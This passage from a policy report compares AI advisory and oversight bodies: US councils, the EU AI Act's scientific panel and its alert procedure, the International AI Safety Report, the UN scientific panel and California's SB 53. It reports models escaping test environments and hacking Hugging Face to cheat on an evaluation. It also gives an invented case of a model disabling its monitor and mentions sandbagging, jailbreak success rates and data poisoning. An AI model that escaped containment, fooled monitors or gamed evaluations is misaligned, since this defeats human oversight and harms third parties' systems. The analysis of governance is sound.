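Officials lead the Force, so it must get most of its technical knowledge from elsewhere. One source is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a standing group of mostly outside advisers. Trump set up its current version through Executive Order 14177, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). Sacks leads the risk study because he co-chairs the council.

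Gold reports that the Force asked PCAST to evaluate risk in three areas. The first is cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure. The second is biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. The third, "model control and accountability", is the vaguest and possibly the most important. It could include models that evade human oversight or help to build their own successors, but it could also be limited to who pays when a model does damage.

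Trump's first appointments to the science council, in March 2026, came largely from the top of the technology industry rather than from science. They included Zuckerberg and Huang, who signed the accord six months later, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. These members can learn a great deal about frontier models from their own staff, but they are far removed from the engineers who run the tests. They also have an obvious interest in what the council concludes about risk and accountability. The quality of the study will probably depend on who drafts it and whether the drafters can see unpublished results from the companies or from government testers.

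The choice of Sacks matters for the same reason. He already had a public view of the accord and is wary of new regulation. Critics would say he had decided beforehand if his study played down the risks, but his allies would find a warning of severe risks much harder to dismiss from him than from a safety campaigner.

The companies are the other main source of information. Kupor told Curi that the Force would stay in close touch with them, and that he would begin by asking the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries for their views. It is sensible to consult both AI companies and other industries, because a power company knows what would happen if an AI system attacked its control room, while an AI company knows whether its model could do it. But the government would still be hearing about the models mainly from the companies that sell them, which is the problem that led Britain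 to set up its own testing team.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on the 25th of the 120 days, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 33rd. If PCAST had based an assessment on the models available in mid-October, it would already need to review that assessment.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 limits how American presidents can take outside advice. Congress passed it partly because it feared that private interests were using government committees to shape policy out of public view. The act covers most groups that a president or federal agency sets up or uses for advice, if at least one member is not a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee.

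Such a committee must file a charter before it meets. Its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and the official who appoints the members must not influence its advice inappropriately. It must announce its meetings and open them to the public, except for sessions on secrets and a few other protected subjects. A federal official attends each meeting and can end it. The public can ask for the committee's papers. Unless a statute provides otherwise, the committee can only advise, and it expires after two years if nobody renews it.

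The act also contains a little-known version of comply or explain. When a committee that advises the president publishes a report, he has one year to tell Congress what he proposes to do about the recommendations or why he will do nothing. He faces no penalty for failing to respond, but if PCAST publishes its risk study, Congress will have a legal basis for demanding an answer.

Courts have sometimes enforced the other rules. In 2020 a federal judge found that a presidential commission on policing had broken the act, because every member came from law enforcement and the commission had not held properly open meetings. The judge later let the government publish the commission's report, but only with a notice about the violation. But balanced membership is hard to define, and some courts have said they have no workable standard for judging it.

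A group can easily avoid the act without breaking it, because a group made up entirely of full-time federal officials is exempt even if it consults outsiders. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney led an energy task force made up of officials, and two campaign groups argued in court that industry lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were effectively members. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument in 2005, ruling that an outsider counts as a member only if they have a vote in the group's decisions or a veto over them. A chief executive could therefore attend every meeting and suggest changes to every draft without bringing the group under the act.

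The Super Intelligence Force almost certainly falls outside the act because all its known members are officials. Clayton also has another option, since the director of national intelligence can exempt his office's advisory committees when he decides that national security prevents them from complying. PCAST has outside members and no such exemption, so the public should be able to watch it adopt its findings. Its working groups can do much of the drafting in private, provided that the full council then considers the result for itself.

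Officials have decent reasons to meet privately. They may have to discuss an unpatched security flaw or what a spy has learned about a Chinese laboratory, and they will disagree more frankly without an audience. The Force could keep these benefits and still publish a list of its meetings with companies and other outsiders, so that anyone could check whether it consulted the consumer and religious groups that Trump mentioned.

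### What became of earlier bodies

The National AI Advisory Committee had the strongest legal basis of the earlier American groups. Congress required it in a 2020 law, and the Commerce Department appointed its first 27 members in April 2022, from companies, universities and non-profit organisations. It worked under the Federal Advisory Committee Act and held public meetings. Its first-year report, published in May 2023, made many recommendations, including that the government create the post of chief responsible AI officer and a council on emerging technology.

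That October President Biden signed an executive order that set up a White House AI Council and led to chief AI officers in federal agencies. These steps only loosely match the committee's recommendations, and plenty of other people were asking for better coordination at the time. A committee that makes dozens of recommendations will usually see some of them carried out, even without influence. Influence is better judged by whether the government did anything it would not have done otherwise, which is very hard to tell from the public record.

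The same order required the Department of Homeland Security to create an AI Safety and Security Board, under a law that lets the department exempt committees from the open-meeting rules. In April 2024 the department named 22 members. They included Amodei, Huang and Pichai, who would sign Trump's accord two years later, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Civil rights leaders, academics, a governor and the heads of an airline and an oil company were also members.

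In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, on who should do what to keep AI safe in critical infrastructure. It asked developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and infrastructure operators to keep people involved in important decisions. The framework was voluntary and appeared nine days after the governing party lost an election. In January 2025 Trump revoked the order behind the board, and the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, ending the board after about nine months. Its informal successor, the Super Intelligence Force, is now working on critical infrastructure again with several of the same companies.

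In September 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, appointed an AI Strategy Task Force of about two dozen people and gave them one month, October, to consult their networks. The members included Joelle Pineau, who had led AI research at Meta before joining the Canadian developer Cohere. The government ran a public consultation during the same 30 days and received submissions from more than 11,000 people.

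The members wrote separate recommendations instead of agreeing on a joint report. This saved weeks of negotiation and let them say what they thought. It also gave the minister such a wide choice of advice that he could find support for most of the policies he might already have wanted. Civil society groups complained that a month was too short and that business had too many seats, and some later organised their own consultation. Solomon had hoped to have the new strategy ready by the end of 2025, but he missed that date. The quick round of advice had saved little time, because the government still had to read it all and decide what to do.

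### Advice to legislatures

A legislature that relies on the government's experts can't easily check the government. The US Congress dealt with this in 1972 by creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which worked for Congress alone. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on its board. Congressional committees requested studies, and the board decided whether to approve them. Staff then did the research with help from a panel of outside experts and interested groups. The final report set out the options and their likely effects without recommending one.

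OTA produced about 750 studies in this way, on subjects from acid rain to polygraph tests. Its final annual budget was about $22 million. In 1995 the new Republican majority in Congress, which had promised to cut government and wanted to start with Congress itself, stopped funding the office, and it closed that September.

Critics faulted OTA for slow studies and for duplicating some of the work of other agencies that served Congress. Its major studies often took a year and a half or more, so some arrived after the vote they were meant to inform. Many conservatives also thought the office leaned towards the Democrats, and they remembered its work on President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. A 1984 paper for OTA had concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect defence was too remote to guide national policy.

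The complaint about speed was fair, and it would be more serious for AI. The complaint about cost was weak, since OTA took only about one per cent of what Congress spent on itself. Having equal numbers from each party on the board had kept either one from controlling the office, but a majority that doubted the need for it could still defund it. Most of the public had never heard of OTA, so few people defended it. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it again. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a team that does some of the same work.

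Legislators can also study a subject themselves. In February 2024 the leaders of both parties in the House of Representatives created a task force on AI with 12 members from each side. Its chairman, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and his Democratic co-chair, Ted Lieu, studied computer science. The task force published its report that December, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. Members of such a task force can introduce its recommendations as bills, which outside experts cannot do, and they already know where the other party will compromise.

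But the report came out 17 days before that Congress ended, and the task force ended with it. Bills that had not passed lapsed, new members arrived, and what the task force's 24 members had learned about the models of 2024 was soon out of date. The main argument for a permanent group is that it could build on what it had already learned. It could ask for a briefing after each important release and would know which witnesses had been right the last time. It would still need its own technical staff, because a few members with computing degrees can't keep up with developers while also doing their legislative work.

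## The European Union's scientific panel and its power to raise an alert

Article 68 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires a permanent scientific panel of experts. Because the panel is required by law, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can't abolish it with an order as a president can abolish a task force. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and helps national authorities. If it suspects that a model is dangerous, it can send the office a qualified alert. The office should then decide within two weeks whether to act, a shorter deadline than all but a few advisory bodies can set for a government.

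### Sixty experts and a late start

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve for two years and can be reappointed. At least four-fifths of them must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of those countries should have at least one member if it has a qualified applicant, and none can have more than three.

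The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly run the panel's secretariat. It manages members' conflicts of interest, and the panel needs its agreement to adopt rules of procedure. The AI Office, which receives the panel's warnings, therefore has some control over how the panel works.

All 60 seats on the panel are filled. Most members work in universities, and the rest come from public bodies, independent research and civil society, according to the European Commission. Eleven are nationals of other countries, one fewer than the rules permit. The members include Yoshua Bengio, who also sat on the first advisory board of Britain's taskforce, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the testing organisation Apollo Research. Members may not work for an AI provider during their term, but former employees can serve, such as Jacob Hilton, who was a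 researcher at OpenAI.

The Commission opened applications for the panel in June 2025. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began that August, but the Commission would not have its full enforcement powers for another year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during that year. It did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026, when ten of the twelve months had passed.

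### The Advisory Forum and the contractors

The Commission appointed a second group, the Advisory Forum, on the same day (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The Forum covers the whole Act, including technical standards and the problems organisations have in applying the rules. Its members come from companies, civil society and universities, and the EU's agencies for cybersecurity and fundamental rights have permanent seats.

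The panel's members sit in a personal capacity, while the forum is meant to bring different interests into the discussion. In November 2026 the forum elected one co-chair from the Portuguese company Starkdata to represent commercial views and another from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, to represent non-commercial views. Forum members also discussed AI companions and AI agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The forum is a sensible place to ask whether a rule would work for a small company, but it cannot issue a qualified alert.

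The Commission also pays technical contractors. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of work on AI safety, including ways to evaluate whether models could help with cyberattacks or chemical or biological weapons, or escape human control. Contractors can spend months building a test, unlike university professors with only a few days to spare. But they do the work the Commission assigns and can't send an alert.

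### How the panel raises an alert

The European Commission's *Article 90*, the official online text of that part of the Act, gives two grounds for an alert. The panel must have reason to suspect one of the following:

- A general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level".
- A general-purpose model meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model "with systemic risk", a legal category for the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

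The first ground concerns the danger a model poses, and the second concerns whether it belongs in the systemic-risk category. A company is supposed to tell the Commission when its model enters that category, but it may fail to do so, or nobody may have noticed that the model qualifies. The alert system is partly meant to catch such models, according to the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 113*). If the Commission then designates a model as posing systemic risk, the company must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking.

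On either ground, the panel needs only a reason to suspect. It doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous, which would usually be impossible without access to the model.

An alert then goes through these steps:

1. Any member can start preparing an alert, without waiting for the AI Office to ask. If at least three members want a hearing with companies or other outsiders, the chair can ask the secretariat to organise one.
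2. The alert must give a point of contact at the company, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information that it gathered itself.
3. More than half of the panel's members must support the alert. The panel then sends it through a secure system, which also lets it correct or withdraw the alert later.
4. The AI Office evaluates the alert and decides whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. If it decides not to, it must close the alert. It has two weeks from the time it receives a complete alert.

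The third step requires a majority of all members, so a member who is on holiday or too busy to read the file has the same effect as one who votes no. The rules of procedure must also provide for a "silence procedure", which normally means that a proposal passes unless enough people object by a deadline. If the panel can use this method for alerts, members who do not respond will help an alert pass.

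Another obstacle is that the regulation provides no fee for alerts that members prepare on their own initiative, although this is where the panel acts most independently. Members receive a fee when the AI Office asks for work and the Commission appoints them to do it. To prepare an alert on their own initiative, a researcher would have to investigate a company in their free time and then persuade 30 colleagues.

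### What the AI Office can do about an alert

The office's main powers are in the European Commission's *Article 91*, European Commission's *Article 92* and European Commission's *Article 93*.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Require a company to supply documents and information | It must state the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it and to its source code | The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states |
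| 93 | Ask a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be "necessary and appropriate" |

Article 92 names a qualified alert about a concrete risk as a particular reason to evaluate a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators' access to include the model's weights and everything the company's own employees can use. The European Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. Britain's AI Security Institute has no comparable right.

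The Commission can also appoint panel members directly as evaluators, without the open call it would normally need for outside experts. It may well need them, because its evaluation unit had only 36 people when the enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for refusing a request under Article 93. It can request mitigation only after an evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk. The article doesn't attach that condition to withdrawal or recall, which is odd because they are much more drastic, though a court would probably expect strong evidence. A company can offer to fix the problem, and the Commission can then make that promise binding and close the matter.

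The Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, only after finding that the company appears to have broken the Act and that there is an urgent risk of serious harm. A qualified alert could supply some of the evidence, but the panel can't order the measures itself.

### How the panel gets company documents

The panel can ask the Commission to make a demand of a company, but it cannot make one itself. The request has to go through several stages.

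A rapporteur, the member who leads a particular task, makes the request for documents with the authorisation of at least a third of the panel. The Commission appoints the rapporteur in consultation with the chair. Members who start work on an alert by themselves therefore seem to need the Commission to appoint a rapporteur before they can ask for documents.

The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than the task requires. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete request to decide whether it is necessary and proportionate, taking account of the company's trade secrets. If the Office refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. If it agrees, the Commission may send the company a formal demand under Article 91, with a deadline and a warning about fines for false or incomplete answers.

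Only the rapporteur and up to two contributors can see what the company sends, and only for a limited time. They must promise to use it only for the purpose in the request, and they must explain how they will keep it safe. The AI Office can still refuse them access if it foresees a security risk.

These limits are understandable, because details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker and 60 people are much more likely to leak a document than three. But they also mean that if the case for an alert depends on company documents, at least 28 of the 31 members who must support it will not have read them. Those members will have to trust a summary, which may itself leave out the confidential parts.

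### An invented case

Suppose a company called Northlake has released a model, and some panel members suspect it can disable the software that monitors it. The company and the dates below are invented, but the voting thresholds and the two-week limits are real.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The rapporteur asks for Northlake's test records, with authorisation from 20 of the 60 members. The request is complete. |
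| 15 March | The AI Office agrees on the last day of its two weeks. The Commission gives Northlake three weeks to reply. |
| 5 April | The records arrive, and the rapporteur and two contributors start to read them. |
| 19 April | The panel votes for an alert by 31 to 29 and sends it the same day. The decision is due by 3 May. |
| 30 April | The AI Office asks the panel to explain one of the tests. The alert no longer counts as complete. |
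| 14 May | The panel answers, which makes the alert complete. |
| 28 May | The AI Office must decide whether to act or close the alert. |

The process would have stopped with only 19 authorisations or 30 votes. The office's question on 30 April also extended the decision from two weeks to more than five. The regulation counts the two weeks from the receipt of a complete alert, so on a plain reading the office gets another two weeks when the answer arrives. It can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the regulation doesn't limit the number of questions. The same rule applies to requests for documents, so the office could have paused the deadline in March as well.

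The whole case takes 88 days. Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra all had successors in less time than that. Northlake might have replaced the model by 28 May, and the AI Office would then have to work out whether the new one had the same fault.

The panel could move much faster if it relied on published research or its members' own tests, because it could vote without asking for documents. If the office then had no questions, a decision would come within 14 days. The alert system therefore works best when somebody has already found good evidence. An alert will take much longer if only the company's records can confirm the panel's suspicion.

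### What an alert can force

The panel can force the AI Office to make a decision, but it can't dictate what the office decides. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert but doesn't have to. *Recital 163* has stronger wording, that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but it is part of the Act's preamble and has no legal force. EU law also limits how far the Commission can delegate such decisions to outsiders.

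Even so, an alert has some value because it forces a decision. An office with 36 evaluators and a long list of companies can easily put off a difficult question, but after an alert it must either act or formally close the file. If it acts, the secretariat must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures.

The AI Office must explain to the panel why it refused a request for documents, but the regulation does not require it to explain why it closed an alert. The office must also report regularly to the AI Board about document requests and inform the board before it acts on an alert. Nothing in Article 90 or the rest of the regulation clearly requires it to tell the board about an alert that it closes.

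The public may not find out about an alert. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless they contain business secrets or affect the EU's strategic interests. Alerts aren't on the list of items for publication, though an alert is arguably a kind of opinion. The system is therefore weaker than comply or explain in one respect, because the AI Office can reject an alert backed by a majority of the panel without publishing a reason.

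There are good arguments for some secrecy. An alert rests on suspicion, and news of one could damage a company that turns out to have done nothing wrong. It could also point hackers to a weakness before anyone had fixed it. The office could still publish a short explanation after closing an alert, without the sensitive details. That would take little effort and would make it harder to bury a warning.

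### The special meeting of October 2026

The panel's first substantial work, four months after its appointment, concerned AI models that had escaped during tests. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also got into outside systems during tests.

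The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and first used them that month. It demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

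On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The agenda covered the loss-of-control incidents, how well people can still monitor new models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks.

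After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The special meeting also covered this subject, but the Commission hasn't said which questions came from the panel.

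The panel appears to have achieved this without sending a qualified alert. The Commission had announced none by late November 2026, though the panel may have sent one privately. The panel had little need for an alert, because the AI Office already knew about the incidents and was asking the companies about them. An alert would have added a formal deadline, but it might have taken weeks to prepare, while the panel could suggest questions straight away. The lack of an alert is therefore weak evidence about whether the system works. A better test will come when the panel is worried about a model and the AI Office isn't.

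Two weaknesses have already appeared, however. The first is legal. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the incidents raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company might argue that an unreleased model falls outside the rules even if it has attacked someone else's computers. The panel could still raise an alert about such a model, but the Commission might have to defend any action in court.

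The other weakness is that the companies answer questions about themselves. Three civil society groups wrote an open letter, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urging EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what companies tell them. They also called on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The panel can help judge whether an answer is plausible, but an evaluation under Article 92 would be a much better way to find out whether it is true.

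The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, almost six months after its members were appointed. Members were still deciding what their initial work should cover in five areas, including cyber risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

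## Panels that publish scientific assessments

Panels that publish assessments cannot force a regulator to make a decision, as the EU's scientific panel can, so their influence depends on whether readers trust their assessments and get them in time.

Two of these panels are international. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, and the other is a new United Nations panel. California's working group was a task force, but its report also reviewed the evidence and is the clearest case so far of such a review leading to a law.

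### From commission to publication

An assessment usually goes through these steps:

1. A government or international organisation commissions it and sets the scope.
2. Somebody chooses a chair and writers.
3. The writers set a cut-off date, after which they stop considering new evidence.
4. Outside experts, and often companies and governments, comment on drafts.
5. The writers decide how to present questions on which the evidence conflicts.
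6. The panel publishes, preferably before a meeting where politicians can use the text.
7. Legislators and officials use it or ignore it.

Because AI changes quickly, a report can become outdated between its cut-off date and publication. Writing of the first *International AI Safety Report* ended on 5 December 2024. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model that were far better than those of earlier models, and the chair had to add a note about them before the report was published in January.

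Conflicting evidence is harder to deal with, because merely listing the studies doesn't help readers understand why they differ. The UN panel had to explain why employment had fallen by about 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs or wages. It concluded that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different methods and looked at different groups of workers, so they don't establish that institutions explain the difference.

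### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report in 2023, and its second full edition came out on 3 February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs it and is ultimately responsible for the text. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led a team of more than 30 writers, who had full discretion over the content. The team included Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to change society fairly gradually, and Tom Davidson, who has written about how AI could speed up its own development. A text that both can accept will be cautious, but it is less likely to reflect only one camp's assumptions.

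Bengio and colleagues sent early drafts to specialists and then a full draft to three groups: an advisory panel nominated by governments, a set of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated panel members. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The panel gives only technical feedback, which the writers use "where appropriate". A government can therefore point out mistakes through its nominee but can't remove findings it dislikes. Neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy.

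Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the AI report's industry reviewers. They know things about their models that the writers don't, but they have a reason to ask for gentler wording. The UN's climate panel publishes the comments on its drafts and the authors' replies, and the AI report's writers could do the same with little effort.

The 2026 edition narrows its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, and adds scenarios and forecasts from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the Forecasting Research Institute. These changes make the report more useful to someone who has to decide about frontier models, but a minister who wants to know whether an AI hiring tool discriminates will need another source.

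Planning for the second edition began in February 2025, and the work took about a year. Before it was finished, Bengio wrote in the foreword to *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the first of two shorter reports, that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". He said significant changes could happen within months, and sometimes weeks.

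That update, from October 2025, covered capabilities and their implications for risk. It reported that the length of tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a human, had risen within a year from 18 minutes to more than two hours. The half-hour figure in the full report four months later is lower because it covers only tasks that agents could complete reliably, so comparing the two figures would give policymakers the wrong trend.

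The update also described a dispute over what the improvements meant. Some researchers thought that new "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, mostly matched patterns. In one study, rephrasing the questions reduced the models' performance by as much as 65%. The update presented this finding beside the models' gold-medal results in mathematics and did not resolve the dispute.

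The next update, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025), dealt with safeguards. It found that skilled attackers who had ten attempts could still get past a model's defences about half the time. It also reported that 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could be enough to plant a hidden fault. Companies were getting better at resisting attacks, but evidence about how well safeguards worked in real use remained limited.

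The updates seem to have stopped after the second. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a web page it revised in June 2026, still mentioned only two. If there has been no third, the series ended in the year when it would have been most useful.

Evidence that other experts use the report is fairly easy to find. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agreed list of priorities for safety research, draws on it for many of its proposals. Politicians at least discuss it. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, joined a session on the new edition during India's AI summit in February (Digital Watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, 2026). It is much harder to find a law that a government would have written differently without the report. This is partly because the report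 deliberately makes no policy recommendations, so there are none to check against new laws.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (UN meeting record). The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate", as quoted by Newsday. China, Russia and America's European allies all voted in favour.

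The members come from all five of the UN's regional groups, with no more than two from any country. By the panel's own figures, American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, yet Americans hold 2 of the 40 seats, the same number as Germans. Nationality is only a rough guide to where someone works or what they know, but the panel gave priority to broad representation, so it probably has fewer members with recent experience of building frontier models. That breadth also lets it speak to governments that had no part in earlier discussions. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are absent from the main talks on governing AI.

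The panel first met in March and published its report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls the report preliminary, with wider consultation of outside experts to follow. So the panel saved time partly by postponing a step that the *International AI Safety Report* completes before publication.

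The panel's report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Besides safety, it covers schools, jobs, farming, human rights and the thousands of languages that AI serves badly. For example, translation software turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia. The panel also found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems were lacking, and that government experts mostly receive whatever test data the developers choose to share.

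The panel listed the questions it couldn't answer with confidence. It didn't know whether productivity gains in particular tasks would add up to growth across an economy, or how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic. It had catalogued more than 40 types of governance instrument but found little evidence about which ones work. Lists like this help officials decide where to spend research money.

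The panel's global assessment does not cover military AI because the General Assembly excluded it from the panel's mandate. For the same reason, the panel left out the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. Governments would probably not have agreed to create the panel without this exclusion.

The mandate also requires the panel to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The panel mostly complies, though it describes a UN-based platform as a promising place for talks between governments, developers and scientists. It may be right, but the panel isn't a neutral judge of that question, because it is a UN body and its secretariat sits in a UN office.

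That restriction did not apply to Guterres, who told governments at the launch not to wait and said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News (2026)). Five days later the report went to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments in Geneva. News coverage was narrower than the report. Rudaw, a Kurdish outlet, led with the lack of any scientific guarantee that AI will stay under human control, and many readers probably learned nothing else about the report.

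Critics questioned the panel's treatment of human responsibility and its ties to donors. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, approved of its statement that decisions about design and deployment cause most harm, but his title charges it with losing sight of the people responsible. Some of the panel's wording supports him, such as a passage on models that may "autonomously choose" to do badly in tests, but the panel also says plainly that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The panel lists its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

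The panel can also publish shorter thematic briefs. Its first, published on 21 September, assessed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The panel released the text unedited so that leaders would have it during the General Assembly's busiest week. The brief described three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three had now come together in a real system, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

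Two months is very fast for an international scientific body. The panel was also careful about what the incident proved. It didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. The press release used stronger language, including the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Busy officials are more likely to read the press release than the brief, so the panel should write both with equal care.

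The next annual report should be ready for a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

Agreement between these bodies is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because some of the same people sit on them. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and sits on the Singapore Consensus's steering committee. Two of his senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are also members of the UN panel, which cites his report several times. The overlap does save work and keep definitions consistent.

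### California's working group and SB 53

Governor Newsom set up the working group when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, who later helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, were the lead writers.

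The group reviewed research on AI and compared it with the history of other industries. Tobacco and oil companies, for example, knew more about the harm their products did than they told the public. These cases are a good argument for transparency, but somebody who began with nuclear power or genetically modified crops might have worried more about rules that hold back a useful technology.

The group took public comments on its draft until early April 2025. Anthropic welcomed the emphasis on transparency and pointed out that no law required developers to have a safety policy or publish one. In the final version that June, the group added that evidence of risks from weapons and loss of control had grown since the draft.

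State senator Scott Wiener, who had also written the vetoed bill, expanded his new bill, SB 53, the following month. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The act's opening findings credit the working group, but the act adopts only some of the group's ideas.

| Idea in the June 2025 report | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Make developers publish more about safety and testing | Adopts it, mainly for large developers |
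| Protect whistleblowers | Protects employees who work on the most serious risks, but not contractors |
| Collect reports of harm after release | Requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and lets the public report them too; ordinary harms fall outside the system |
| Encourage outside evaluation and protect researchers who do it | Makes large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't make them use any or give researchers legal protection |
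| Make companies disclose where they get training data | Leaves it out; an earlier California law covers part of it |
| Choose thresholds to suit each rule and keep them up to date | Combines computing power with company revenue, and has a state department review the definitions every year |

Outside scrutiny fared worst in SB 53. An earlier version would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. The final law makes companies describe their safety work but does much less to help anyone check it.

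The table also overstates the group's influence in places. Wiener's bill already protected whistleblowers before the draft report appeared, so the match in that row is little evidence that the report shaped the bill. The transparency rules are better evidence, because he added them after the final report and cited it as the reason. Newsom had commissioned the report, which made it awkward for him to veto a bill that followed it. International panels lack this advantage because no one who commissions their work can sign a law that applies worldwide.

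### The comparison with the climate panel

People who propose a scientific panel for AI nearly always mention the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Two UN agencies set it up in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. Volunteer scientists write its main reports, and governments then approve a summary for policymakers line by line.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | California group | IPCC |
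|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to produce | About a year | Under five months from appointment, for a preliminary report | Nearly nine months | About four years from outline to the 2021 report on climate science |
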